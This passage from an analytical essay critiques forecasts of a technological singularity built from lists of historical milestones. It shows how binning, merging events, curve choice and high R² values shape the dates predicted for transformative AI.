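Computing is harder to date. Bekar and colleagues write that the computer clearly wasn't a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that there was no definite point at which it became one. The date is therefore uncertain by 40 years, almost as long as the 44 years between the transistor and Internet milestones on Modis's 2025 list.

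In a footnote, Open Philanthropy also suggests dating an event to when its eventual impact becomes practically guaranteed. The Industrial Revolution may have reached that point by 1810, even though most of its impact came later, and Open Philanthropy thinks of AI's impact in the same way. Under this rule, a transformative event could happen decades before anyone could see it in the statistics.

### How large is "transformative"?

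These choices matter more because people disagree about how large an event to look for. The definition that compares transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from Open Philanthropy, which says that most people who encounter it imagine something much smaller. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the meaning of "comparable" is still unclear. They also collect looser definitions, including one that requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Another defines transformative AI by its capabilities, somewhere between performing a narrow task and superintelligence, so it can't be used to choose past events.

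They propose three levels instead, all of which require a change that is practically irreversible:

- *Narrowly transformative* AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative* AI affects most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- *Radically transformative* AI also changes the measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

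The name of the middle level, "transformative AI", may cause confusion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it for a change on the scale of electricity, while Open Philanthropy uses it for one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative".

The choice of level greatly changes the length of the list. Only the Industrial Revolution has met the highest standard since 1750. Kishtainy counts three industrial revolutions, based on steam, electricity and information technology, and thinks AI is probably a separate general purpose technology. Modis's 2025 list has five milestones for the same period. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's table of general purpose technologies has eight: steam power, factories, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the Internet. The narrow level would add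 nuclear weapons and many other technologies, because irreversibility alone excludes few of them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the QWERTY keyboard among their examples of technologies that society can no longer easily abandon.

With the highest threshold, human history has only two events, farming and industry. They give one interval, so there is no ratio between intervals and no trend to extend. Goth got a second interval by adding the origin of a species. A lower threshold provides enough intervals to fit a curve, but the curve then predicts events of that smaller size. The milestone Modis forecasts for 2050–2052 would be comparable to AI or the Internet. By Open Philanthropy's measures, the whole computing revolution so far falls well short of the industrial one, so even if Modis's trend holds, it gives no date for transformative AI in Open Philanthropy's sense.

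## What merging and splitting do to a fitted trend

Each regrouping of Goth's list changed one event. Modis merged hundreds of dates with a single procedure, which affects the trend more than any one entry does.

### How Modis makes his milestones

He works in four steps.

1. He pools the dates from all his lists, 302 by his own count in 2002 and 128 in 2025.
2. He sorts them into time bins that widen geometrically into the past, so that each bin is a fixed number of times wider than the next younger one.
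3. He turns each cluster of dates into one canonical milestone and dates it to the cluster's peak. In 2025 he located the peak with a weighted average of the dates in the cluster.
4. He measures the intervals between the milestones.

Averaging can date a milestone before some of the events it includes. In the 2025 study, 19 of the 128 entries went into the milestone for modern physics, which includes electricity, cars and the First World War. Their average date is 104 years before 2000, which is 18 years before the war began. Merging also makes it harder to justify treating all milestones as equally important. Modis wrote in 2002 that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs. By that reasoning, a milestone made from 19 entries should be more important than one made from a single entry, but he gives them the same importance.

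Some merging is necessary. If three authors date the Renaissance to 480, 500 and 520 years ago, they mean one event, and keeping all three dates would create two false intervals of 20 years. Modis denied that his bins were arbitrary. He plotted the dates on several linear graphs, then chose the bins so that "each bucket receives one cluster of milestones".

### Why the bins produce a constant ratio

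Suppose each bin is q times as wide as the next younger one, with its edges q times as far back, and that one milestone sits in the middle of each bin. The milestones then lie c, cq, cq², cq³ and so on years before the date from which the compiler counts, where c is a constant. The interval between two neighbours is

cqⁿ⁺¹ − cqⁿ = c(q − 1)qⁿ,

and the next interval towards the present is c(q − 1)qⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second by the first gives

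r = 1/q.

The compiler therefore sets r by choosing how fast the bins widen. Bins that double in width give r = 1/2, and bins that triple give r = 1/3. The singularity date is also fixed, at the date the compiler counts back from. This is because the interval after the milestone at cqⁿ, divided by 1 − r, is exactly cqⁿ, which is the time from that milestone to the date the compiler counts from. Modis counts back from 2000, so perfectly regular bins would give him a singularity date of 2000. The only historical fact this derivation uses is that every bin contains at least one event.

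Real milestones don't all fall in the middle of their bins, but this matters less than one might expect. A simulation simple enough to do on a calculator shows why. It assumes a history with no acceleration, in which the same number of equally important events happen every year for about 160,000 years. It divides that history into 14 bins, from 10 to 20 years ago, 20 to 40 years ago, and so on up to 163,840 years ago, and picks one event at random from each.

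The decimals of π, taken in pairs (14, 15, 92, 65, 35 and so on), can serve as random numbers. The first pair puts the youngest milestone 14% of the way back through its bin, 11.4 years ago. The next two put milestones 23 and 76.8 years ago, and the fourteenth puts one about 108,000 years ago. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 13 intervals has an R² of 0.986 and gives an r of 0.51 and a singularity date five years after the present. Other random numbers would change the details, but r would stay near 1/2 because the bins double in length.

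This result depends on the simulated history having events in every bin, however narrow. If it had only one event per century, most of the youngest bins would be empty and would add nothing to the list. Similarly, 302 dates spread evenly over 15 billion years would be about 50 million years apart, so hardly any would fall within human history. Modis's bins can't have created the whole acceleration, because the pooled dates already crowd towards the present. That crowding may come from history or from the compilers. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, blames list makers who lock their timelines to the present day.

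The bins smooth out departures from a constant ratio wherever dates are plentiful. For example, Modis noticed in his 2002 paper that important events came at a "rather constant rate" from about 800 million to 20 million years ago. He named ten that he judged roughly evenly spaced, including the first amphibians, reptiles, birds and flowering plants. But his canonical milestones for the same period fall 430, 210, 130, 55 and 28.5 million years ago. The intervals between them shrink from 220 million years to 26.5 million, so the merged list shows an eightfold acceleration over a period he described as steady.

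### Changing the bins

The 2002 paper prints the original lists, so anyone can regroup the dates. The thirteen lists have 33 dates from the last 20,000 years, excluding entries dated to the present. The table shows the result of grouping these dates into two sets of bins, one with edges at powers of two years before 2000 and the other at powers of three. Each milestone is the average date in its bin, and empty bins are skipped. These are recalculations, not Modis's results.

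| Bin edges | Milestones | r | R² | Next event | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 16, 32 … years before 2000 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.980 | 2015 | 2039 |
| 3, 9, 27, 81 … years before 2000 | 7 | 0.34 | 0.996 | 2009 | 2016 |

The values of r are close to the 1/2 and 1/3 that the bins alone would produce. Both fits are excellent, so readers can't tell from R² that the ratio depends on the bins.

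Other compilers have found different ratios without drawing a histogram. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber arranged history since modern humans left Africa so that each interval is half as long as the one before. He measured time in 80-year lifetimes and started 2⁹ lifetimes, or about 41,000 years, before his end point. Choosing one event for each power of two is the same as filling geometric bins by hand. Schmidhuber himself suggested that the pattern may arise because people's memories and history books devote equal space to exponentially longer stretches of the past.

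Aunger (2024), in *On Trends and Periods in Big History*, compared schemes for dividing up the history of the universe and found that they had from eight to 28 periods. He asked whether the number only reflects how closely each scheme's author is looking. One scheme he describes, by David LePoire, makes each period about a third as long as the last. If the number of periods does depend on how closely the author looks, so does r, the ratio between the lengths of successive periods, because dividing the same time span more finely brings r closer to 1.

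### Regrouping the 14 milestones

The merged lists tend to travel without the bins that produced them. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) uses the canonical milestones as a ready-made data series. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, presents his latest 14 milestones in a short table and doesn't describe the binning, although the dates are the ones he obtained from binned data in 2025. Counted in years before 2000, they are:

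| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire | 700,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | Burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 |
| 5 | Agriculture, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 |
| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 |
| 7 | Classical thought, democracy | 2,536 | 1,121 |
| 8 | Zero, decimals | 1,415 | 928 |
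| 9 | Renaissance, printing | 487 | 287 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 46 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 |
| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | −23 | unknown |

Modis fits a logistic trend to these milestones. The effect of regrouping is easier to follow with the constant-ratio trend, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 13 intervals. In this fit, r is 0.43 and R² is 0.979, and the next event would fall in 2028, 5.5 years after AI.

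The next table shows the same calculation for altered versions of the list. The results are recalculated from Modis's dates and are not his own forecasts.

| Version of the list | Intervals | R² | Next event | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 13 | 0.979 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Burial and rock art merged, dated 100,000 years before 2000 | 12 | 0.952 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Milestones 12 and 13 merged, dated 1949 | 12 | 0.975 | 2034 | 2042 |
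| Milestones 12 and 13 merged, dated 1995 | 12 | 0.985 | 2033 | 2040 |
| Smartphone added, dated 2007 | 14 | 0.980 | 2026 | 2028 |
| AI folded into the Internet, dated 1995 | 12 | 0.984 | 2004 | 2011 |
| List starts with agriculture | 9 | 0.972 | 2033 | 2042 |
| List starts with the Renaissance | 5 | 0.895 | 2037 | 2056 |

Merging the transistor and the Internet is easy to defend. Panov has a single information revolution in 1950, and Kishtainy counts information technology as one industrial revolution. Modis also puts the structure of DNA in one milestone and the sequencing of the genome in the next, though the first led to the second. Merging the two milestones removes a short interval and delays the predicted next event by about five years, whichever date the merged milestone gets.

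**Adding the smartphone.** The smartphone is a more doubtful addition, but people do suggest milestones like it. Modis recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was "just as important as the Internet". He asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, or whether anyone will know what Facebook was in a thousand years. That is a fair reply, but the same questions apply to his own milestone for 2023, which includes social media. Adding Facebook in 2004 gives almost exactly the same forecast as adding the smartphone in 2007, and in either case the next milestone is already due.

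**Merging AI into the Internet** moves the next predicted event to 2004, 24 years earlier than when AI is listed separately. Most of the difference arises because the forecast starts from 1995 instead of 2023. A historian could reasonably treat both as stages of the computing revolution, particularly so soon after 2023. The merged list is also the one Modis had before adding AI.

R² does not help in choosing between these versions. Among the six that begin with fire, the predicted date of the next event ranges from 2004 to 2034, while R² stays between 0.952 and 0.985. Dating the merged milestone to 1995 gives the best fit, followed closely by treating AI as part of the Internet. Both fit better than the original list.

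Even with the list unchanged, the forecast depends on where the extrapolation starts. The fitted line puts the interval between the Internet and AI at under 13 years, but it was 28. Continuing from the line gives 2028. Continuing from the actual interval of 28 years, with the same r, gives 2035 and a singularity date of about 2045. (The singularity date of 2046 given earlier for the 2025 list also starts from the latest actual interval.)

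### A test of whether regrouping matters

*The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) proposes a test of whether an acceleration is real. If it is, the date on which the trend converges, or singularity date, should stay about the same whether the list includes only the largest events or many smaller ones too. The ratio between intervals should change, because it depends on the number of events listed.

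Keeping every second milestone is a simple way to try this. Using only the even-numbered ones, from *Homo sapiens* to AI, lowers r from 0.43 to 0.19 but leaves the singularity date at 2033. The odd-numbered ones, from fire to the Internet, give 2009, so the date is stable only if the list still ends with AI.

Passing the test wouldn't be strong evidence of acceleration. With one milestone per geometric bin, the singularity date falls near the date from which the compiler counts, however wide the bins are. The steady history in the simulation would pass too. The test is better at exposing a poor trend than at confirming a good one. It would be more informative with events that nobody had sorted into geometric bins.

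### Why recent events move the date

The forecast for the next interval is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the past intervals. With n intervals, the weight on interval number i is

wᵢ = 1/n + 6(i − (n + 1)/2)/[n(n − 1)].

For the 13 intervals on Modis's list, the weights rise steadily from −0.15 for the oldest to +0.31 for the newest. The fifth interval, from agriculture to writing, has a weight of zero. Doubling the newest interval would make the forecast interval about 24% longer. Doubling the oldest would make it about 10% shorter, because the fitted trend would fall more steeply.

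So the same proportional change has only about twice as much effect on the forecast when made to the newest interval as when made to the oldest, but a change of a given number of years has much more effect on the newest. Our World in Data dates the controlled use of fire to a million years ago instead of 700,000. Using that date moves Modis's first milestone by 300,000 years and the forecast by about six months. Moving AI from 2023 to 2018 makes the forecast more than five years earlier, at 2023. Part of that shift comes from the shorter final interval, but most of it occurs because the forecaster counts from the latest event.

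Ancient events matter more for R². The intervals on the list shrink from 400,000 years to 28, a factor of about 14,000. R² compares the line's errors with the total variation in the logarithms of these intervals, and the four oldest intervals account for 54% of that variation. The line is wrong about the recent interval from the Internet to AI by a factor of more than two, but this reduces R² by only about half a percentage point.

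The table of regroupings shows the same contrast. Merging burial with rock art lowers R² from 0.979 to 0.952 and moves the predicted date of the next event by about a year. Merging the transistor with the Internet at the earlier date leaves R² almost unchanged, at 0.975, but moves the predicted date by more than five years. Starting with the Renaissance removes the ancient intervals and lowers R² to 0.895, even though the remaining events are the best documented of the original list.

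Modis reports an R² of 0.980 for his own logistic fit, but this probably isn't the same measure as the straight line's similar R². He compares the fitted complexities with the observed ones, apparently without taking logarithms. On that scale, the three newest intervals account for about three-quarters of the variation and the Stone Age for very little. His R² is therefore more informative about the recent past than the straight line's, but it depends on very few intervals.

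### Modis's robustness check

In his 2025 study, Modis checked whether his forecast depended on including minor events by running the analysis with all 128 dates and again with only the 56 "major" ones. The forecasts for the milestone after AI were close, at 2052 with the full set and 2050 with the major dates. The gap was larger for the two milestones after that, at 2092 versus 2085 and 2163 versus 2142.

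The agreement is reassuring about one kind of error, since a few minor or eccentric entries in the pooled data evidently don't drive the forecast. The check also covers some variation in milestone dates, because the date for writing and the wheel differs by about 800 years between the two versions and the date for the Renaissance by 55.

But the two versions share most of their structure. The 56 dates are a subset of the 128, and Modis explains that they already have much of the influence in the full set because they appear in it several times. Both versions use bins that widen geometrically and end up with 14 milestones. The bins do even more to determine the milestones in the smaller version, where Modis describes the clustering as "rudimentary" and takes the average date in each bin. Both versions also date the Internet to 1995 and AI to 2023, so the final interval is identical.

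The constant-ratio trend passes this check by an even wider margin. Switching between the two sets of dates moves its predicted next event by about four months, from late 2028 to mid-2028. Because this forecast is more than 20 years earlier than Modis's and both pass, getting similar forecasts from the 128 dates and the 56 is weak evidence for either one.

Modis also argues that leaving out early milestones would make little difference. In his study of entropy and complexity, he says that dropping the Big Bang and the first stars would change his fitted curves "only imperceptibly", and that dropping everything before humans wouldn't change them significantly. In 2025 he extended the argument to several human milestones before the Renaissance.

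He is right about his own curve, because the early milestones have almost no weight in his formula. But this also means that the 700,000-year span of the list adds little support to the forecast, which depends mainly on five intervals since the Renaissance. The early milestones do matter somewhat for the straight line, where leaving out everything before the Renaissance lengthens the forecast interval from 5.5 years to nearly 14.

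A stricter test would change what the two versions share. Modis could sort the 128 dates into wider and narrower bins, shift the bin edges, or count back from a year other than 2000. He could also merge and split the milestones since the Renaissance, to which his forecast is most sensitive. Checking the last two milestones is especially important, because neither set of dates includes an alternative to 1995 or 2023.

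## Which curve is fitted and what a high R² shows

Changing the curve can move a forecast as far as changing the list of events. Researchers have published exponential, logistic and hyperbolic fits to Modis's 2002 milestones, and all three follow the past closely. The exponential implies infinitely many milestones by 2020, and the hyperbola implies infinitely many by 2029. The logistic implies that milestones have been getting rarer since about 1990.

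### Modis's exponential and logistic fits

In 2002, Modis fitted two curves, an exponential and a logistic, to the complexity of his milestones, with the milestone's number on the horizontal axis. The exponential has two adjustable constants and multiplies complexity by 2.13 at each step, so it is a constant-ratio trend with r = 0.47. The logistic has three constants and starts with almost the same ratio, 0.46, but its rate peaks at milestone number 27.89, just before the Internet.

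Modis judged the fits by chi-square, which is the sum of the squared distances from the points to the curve, with each distance measured in units of that point's estimated error. If the curve is right and the errors are realistic, chi-square should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of points (27 here) minus the number of adjustable constants.

| Curve | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | Confidence level | Next three milestones |
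|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 28.3 | 25 | 30% | 2008, 2015, 2018 |
| Logistic | 20.2 | 24 | 70% | 2033, 2078, 2147 |

The dates are measured from the Internet milestone in 1995. The 2002 paper measured the same intervals from 2000, which put the next milestone on the logistic in 2038, but Modis uses 2033 in his later update. The curves diverge quickly after that, and the tenth future milestone comes in 2020 on the exponential and around the year 22,200 on the logistic.

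Each confidence level is the probability that random error would produce a chi-square at least as large as the one observed if the curve were correct. A level of 30% is no reason to reject a curve, so both fits are acceptable. The two levels, 70% and 30%, add up to 100% only by coincidence and are not the odds of one curve against the other.

The curves give opposite forecasts because the logistic has an extra constant that sets the position of its peak. That peak is hard to predict from early data, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* also finds. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* therefore treats Modis's data as consistent with either the first half of a logistic or the run-up to a singularity.

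With Modis's published constants, the exponential and logistic curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.5 over the whole history of the universe. They differ most at the last interval, from the transistor to the Internet, which lasted 45 years. The exponential gives about 29 years for it and the logistic about 42.

A direct comparison favours the logistic more than the 70% and 30% suggest. Adding a useless constant to a curve lowers chi-square by about 1 on average. The logistic's extra constant lowered it by 8.1, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But this result depends on the assumed errors, which Modis chose arbitrarily for the newest milestones. Doubling the error for the last interval would cut that interval's contribution to chi-square to a quarter. Modis also objected on common-sense grounds that, under the exponential, people still alive in 2026 would have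 seen all the change that can ever take place.

In his later work, which uses the shorter list of 14 milestones, Modis puts the peak at number 13.71, between the Internet and AI, or about 2015. This is 25 years later than in the 2002 paper, and in both cases the peak falls just before the newest event on the list. For the 14 milestones, the logistic and the straight line that leads to a singularity in 2033 both have an R² of about 0.98, though on different scales.

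### Korotayev's hyperbolas

Korotayev used the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had reproduced, which omits the Big Bang and so has 27 milestones and 26 intervals. He plotted the event rates against the time remaining until t*, with both axes logarithmic, and chose the t* that gave the best fit. His result was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989.

For Panov's list, the same procedure gave

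rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991.

Both exponents are so close to 1 that he drops them, which leaves the simple hyperbola C/(t* − t).

This agreement between independently compiled lists convinced Korotayev. The fitted curves also agree on the constant C, which is about 2 in both, and on the exponent, which he found even more impressive than the dates. A third hyperbola, fitted to world population, gives a date of 2027, though he admits that such close agreement between the dates involves a good deal of coincidence.

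World population stopped following its hyperbolic trend in the early 1970s, decades before the singularity date, and its growth has since been slowing towards a logistic trend. Korotayev thinks the pace of global change has begun to slow in the same way, so he interprets the date as an inflection point rather than an explosion.

The slowdown Korotayev describes may be real, but it doesn't follow from the fit, because a hyperbola rises faster and faster all the way to t* and has no inflection point. He infers the slowdown from population data and from other writers' work on economic and technological growth. He reports an R² of 0.999 for the hyperbola, although he believes it no longer describes events.

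### Why R² is so close to 1

The two axes of Korotayev's graph are not independent measurements. Let xᵢ be the time from event i to t*. The interval after that event is the difference between neighbouring values, xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁, and the rate is

rate = 1/(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁).

Now let qᵢ be the fraction of the remaining time that is still left when the next event occurs, so that xᵢ₊₁ = qᵢxᵢ. Then

rate = [1/(1 − qᵢ)]/xᵢ.

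This is true of any list of dates, whatever history it describes. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(rate) = −log(xᵢ) + log[1/(1 − qᵢ)].

The first term on the right is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1. All departures from it come from the second term, which is small unless an event uses up hardly any of the time remaining. On Modis's list, 1/(1 − qᵢ) is between 1.3 and 3.0 for all 26 intervals and averages about 2, which is why C is about 2. Over the same list, x falls from 10 billion years to 79 years, a factor of more than 100 million. Because the points vary far more along the x-axis than around the line, R² has to be close to 1.

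An evenly spaced list would not give a high R². If events came every thousand years, 1/(1 − qᵢ) would be large for early events and small for late ones, cancelling the first term and leaving a constant rate. A high R² therefore shows that the gaps between listed events grow roughly in proportion to their distance from t*. But geometric bins push a list towards that pattern, and the fit cannot show whether the pattern comes from history or from the compiler's choice of events.

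The exponent and C are weaker evidence than Korotayev supposes. Any list of events spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale will have an exponent near 1, and C depends on how finely the compiler divides history. The formula C = 1/(1 − r) gives an r of 0.51 for one list and 0.47 for the other, so Modis and Panov divided the past at similar levels of detail.

R² is also a poor measure of how accurate the individual rates are. Doubling a random half of the 26 rates and halving the rest would lower R² only to about 0.98.

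A high R² is even less useful for choosing the singularity date. The next table shows power laws fitted to Modis's 27 dates with t* set to different years and the exponent and C adjusted each time. The first row reproduces Korotayev's result, and the others are recalculations. The last column compares each fit's sum of squared errors with the first row's.

| Singularity date | R² | Squared error, compared with 2029 |
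|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.9989 | 1.0 |
| 2058 | 0.9988 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.9984 | 1.4 |
| 2200 | 0.9973 | 2.4 |
| 2500 | 0.9939 | 5.5 |

Setting the singularity date, t*, to 2500 still gives an R² of 0.994, because most of the events on the list are so old that moving t* by five centuries barely changes their distance from it. The ratio of squared errors is more informative, because it doesn't compare the errors with the enormous total variation. If the scatter around the line is random, a conventional 95% range for the singularity date runs from the early 2000s to the early 2070s. Two lists that each leave the date this uncertain could easily have given answers decades apart, so their two-year agreement is partly luck.

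The method also gives hyperbolas for slowdowns. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, applied it to the universe after the Big Bang, where the rate of new developments fell. He measured time from the Big Bang instead of towards a future singularity, and R² was 0.999996. He sees a "perfect symmetry" between the cosmic slowdown and the acceleration on Earth. The algebra above offers a more mundane explanation, since it also holds when x is the time since a starting point and the rate is one divided by the gap between neighbouring events. Whatever zero is chosen, events will give a hyperbola around it if each one's distance from that zero is a roughly constant multiple of the previous one's.

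### A combinatorial model and a later date

A theoretical reason to expect a hyperbola would be stronger evidence for that curve than a slightly higher R². In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and Vittorio Loreto propose such a reason. They start from the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists. New things come from combining old ones, so the more there is to combine, the faster new things arrive.

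Suppose there are three elements, A, B and C. Three single elements, three pairs and one triple are available to build on. If each single element leads to something new with weight α, each pair with weight α² and the triple with α³, the total is

3α + 3α² + α³ = (1 + α)³ − 1.

For M elements the total is (1 + α)^M − 1. When M is large the 1 hardly matters, so each new element multiplies the rate of innovation by 1 + α. Writing β for the natural logarithm of 1 + α and ρ for the rate, this means

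dρ/dt = βρ².

The solution is a hyperbola with C = 1/β. The model therefore derives Korotayev's curve from a mechanism, which is an advance on noticing that the curve fits. In the milestone version, however, the elements are the milestones, so the model treats the Renaissance as arising from combinations of 22 earlier milestones, including the Milky Way, the first mammals and the wheel.

Bellina and colleagues interpret α as the fraction of possible combinations that succeed. They estimate it at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, and take these similar values as a sign that the process is similar. But α changes when the compiler merges events. Dropping every second milestone from a list with r = 1/2 reduces r to 1/4, which raises β from about 0.5 to 0.75 and α from about 0.65 to 1.12, even though a fraction of combinations cannot exceed 1.

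The mechanism doesn't always lead to a singularity either. For US patents, the elements are the codes the patent office uses to classify technologies. The number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes, and because the number of codes rose at a steady pace until about 1980, patents grew exponentially over time with no singularity. The same theory of innovation can therefore produce trends with different shapes, depending on what is counted as an element.

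**The refit.** Bellina and colleagues fix the hyperbola to the latest interval on each list and estimate only β. For Modis's list, that interval is 45 years, which they date from 1970, and β is 0.513. The singularity date is then

t* = 1970 + 45/0.513 ≈ 2058,

with a stated error of about 18 years. (They also give it as 2057.) A single interval has a great deal of influence here. If it had been 35 years instead of 45, the date would have been almost 20 years earlier. They acknowledge "ambiguity and arbitrariness" in the result and call a reliable estimate almost impossible.

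Much of the difference from Korotayev's 2029 arises because Bellina and colleagues count Modis's dates back from 2020, while Modis counts them back from 2000. This moves the Internet from 1995 to 2015, and the milestone for the transistor and the structure of DNA from 1950 to 1970. Correcting the error moves the singularity date earlier, to 2038. Bellina and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to newer data and different fitting techniques, but their list uses Modis's ages unchanged. They did convert Panov's dates correctly.

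| Method | Modis's 2002 list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's geometric progression | not applied | 2004 |
| Modis's exponential | 2020 | not applied |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2029 | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues, as published | 2057–2058 | 2016 |
| The same, with Modis's dates counted from 2000 | 2038 | 2016 |

Panov's column is the fairer comparison because no calendar error affects it. Three techniques applied to one list give dates spread over 23 years, while Korotayev's technique applied to two lists gives dates two years apart. The agreement between his two dates therefore depends on using the same technique for both lists.

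**Does a discrete model have a singularity?** Bellina and colleagues argue that the singularity is a product of treating time and events as continuous. Real milestones arrive one at a time, and a model that advances in steps has a finite value at every date. As an illustration, they use the 45-year interval to project intervals of about 30 and then about 20 years, which puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065. Because 2065 is later than the singularity date of 2057, they conclude that the discrete model has passed the singularity.

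The projection still reaches a date before which infinitely many milestones occur, only later. Each step multiplies the rate by 1 + β, or 1.513, so each interval is 0.66 times the one before. The intervals in a constant-ratio trend like this add up to a finite total. After 2065 the milestones come in 2078, 2087 and so on, with infinitely many before about 2103, or 2083 with the calendar corrected.

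Calculating the rate in fixed steps of one year from 1970, with the same equation and constants, keeps it finite, but it still exceeds a million milestones a year before 2070. Bellina and colleagues are right that real systems never reach infinity. They also say their model leaves out the resource limits and other outside factors that would slow growth, so it can't predict when a slowdown will come.

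### A chart that points to the present

In 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum agreed with much of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* but objected to its "Countdown to Singularity" chart. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the present. He extended its straight line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart.

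The chart has two logarithmic axes, with years before the present along the bottom and the time to the next event up the side. A straight line like Kurzweil's makes each interval a roughly fixed fraction of the event's age. On Modis's milestones the fraction is about half, so an event 10,000 years ago should be followed by another 5,000 years later, and an event a month ago by another within about two weeks. Because ages are counted back from the present, the intervals shrink toward zero as the line approaches the present, and anyone who extends it will find a singularity there.

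Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, because the time axis can't go into the future. The chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. To project a trend, he said, one should use a linear time axis and a logarithmic scale for the quantity itself, and check that the growth won't level off. He referred Drum to another of his charts, which shows how long communication technologies such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use.

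He is right about the axis. Moving its zero from the present to 2029, as Korotayev does, raises the expected interval in 2005 from nothing to about 12 years but shifts the position of agriculture by only about 0.2%. Prehistoric data therefore fit both versions equally well, and Drum's absurd result comes entirely from the choice of zero.

But the milestones also don't form a straight line on Kurzweil's preferred plot, as they would if the intervals halved in a fixed number of years. On Modis's 2002 list, the intervals halved about every 3,300 years between agriculture and classical Greece, and about every 175 years between the Renaissance and the transistor. Kurzweil also allows for a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows, and this curve would bend in the right direction. As he told Drum, neither it nor an ordinary exponential ever reaches a mathematical singularity.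 The milestone chart therefore supports the claim that change has accelerated but gives no date for a singularity, so Kurzweil's date of 2045 has to rest on his other arguments about computing.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly generalized Drum's complaint in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that any such log-log chart will show a singularity "now", whenever its author lives. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. Kelly made a similar point about ordinary charts of exponential growth, using drawings by Philip Winston. The curve seems to become vertical at its right-hand edge, but after another ten years of growth, that stretch looks flat and a newer one looks vertical.

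Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, again called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth, with no special point. By "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, so his claim did not require infinite growth. He argued that growth can look the same everywhere on a chart and still transform the world once it reaches a certain level. The Internet's early doublings, such as from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, interested a few thousand scientists, while later doublings affected everyone.

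Kelly's objection holds against exponentials and charts with their zero at the present, but not against a hyperbola with a freely chosen t*, because a true hyperbola becomes vertical at the same date for every observer. To check whether the date stays the same, we can calculate what past forecasters would have predicted from only the milestones that had already happened. With r = 1/2, the singularity comes as long after the latest milestone as that milestone came after the previous one. The dates below come from applying this rule to Modis's 2002 list.

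| Latest milestone | Previous milestone | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, 1461 | Zero and decimals, 560 | 2362 |
| Steam engine, 1775 | Renaissance, 1461 | 2089 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | Steam engine, 1775 | 2025 |
| Transistor, 1950 | Modern physics, 1900 | 2000 |
| Internet, 1995 | Transistor, 1950 | 2040 |

A forecaster in 1800 using this method and this list would have put the singularity almost three centuries ahead, so Kelly is wrong about Franklin if Franklin had used them too. If the trend were exact, the date would have stayed the same from row to row, but it came forward by more than 350 years and then moved back by 40. A real forecaster in 1800 would also have had to compile his own list without knowing which events later historians would remember. Every extra milestone he took from his own century would have brought his singularity closer to 1800.

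## Selection and population growth as explanations of the acceleration

Selection and population growth could each explain the acceleration without people having become more inventive. If every generation favours its own recent past, as a forecaster in 1800 might have done, the intervals between events will shrink toward the present on any list, whatever the real pace of change. In the second explanation, important innovations have come faster, but only because there have been more people to make them.

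### Even spacing on a logarithmic scale

The blog Deep Freeze 9 proposed both explanations in January 2006, in two posts about Kurzweil's charts. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* covers selection. The blogger imagines someone in 1600 listing as many momentous events for the previous century as we would for 1900 to 2000. Someone compiling a list today would reduce that earlier century to "the Reformation" but give radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet separate entries.

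The argument assumes that the compiler of a list wants to cover a very long period but also include some recent events, to make the list relevant to readers. The recent events would overlap on a linear scale, so the compiler spreads events evenly along a logarithmic scale instead, which is log-uniform selection.

To see what this does to the intervals, number the events backwards from the newest and let tᵢ be the age of event i in years before the present. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale means that

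log tᵢ₊₁ − log tᵢ = constant.

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so tᵢ₊₁/tᵢ is also constant. Call it k. Subtracting tᵢ from both sides of tᵢ₊₁ = ktᵢ gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (k − 1)tᵢ.

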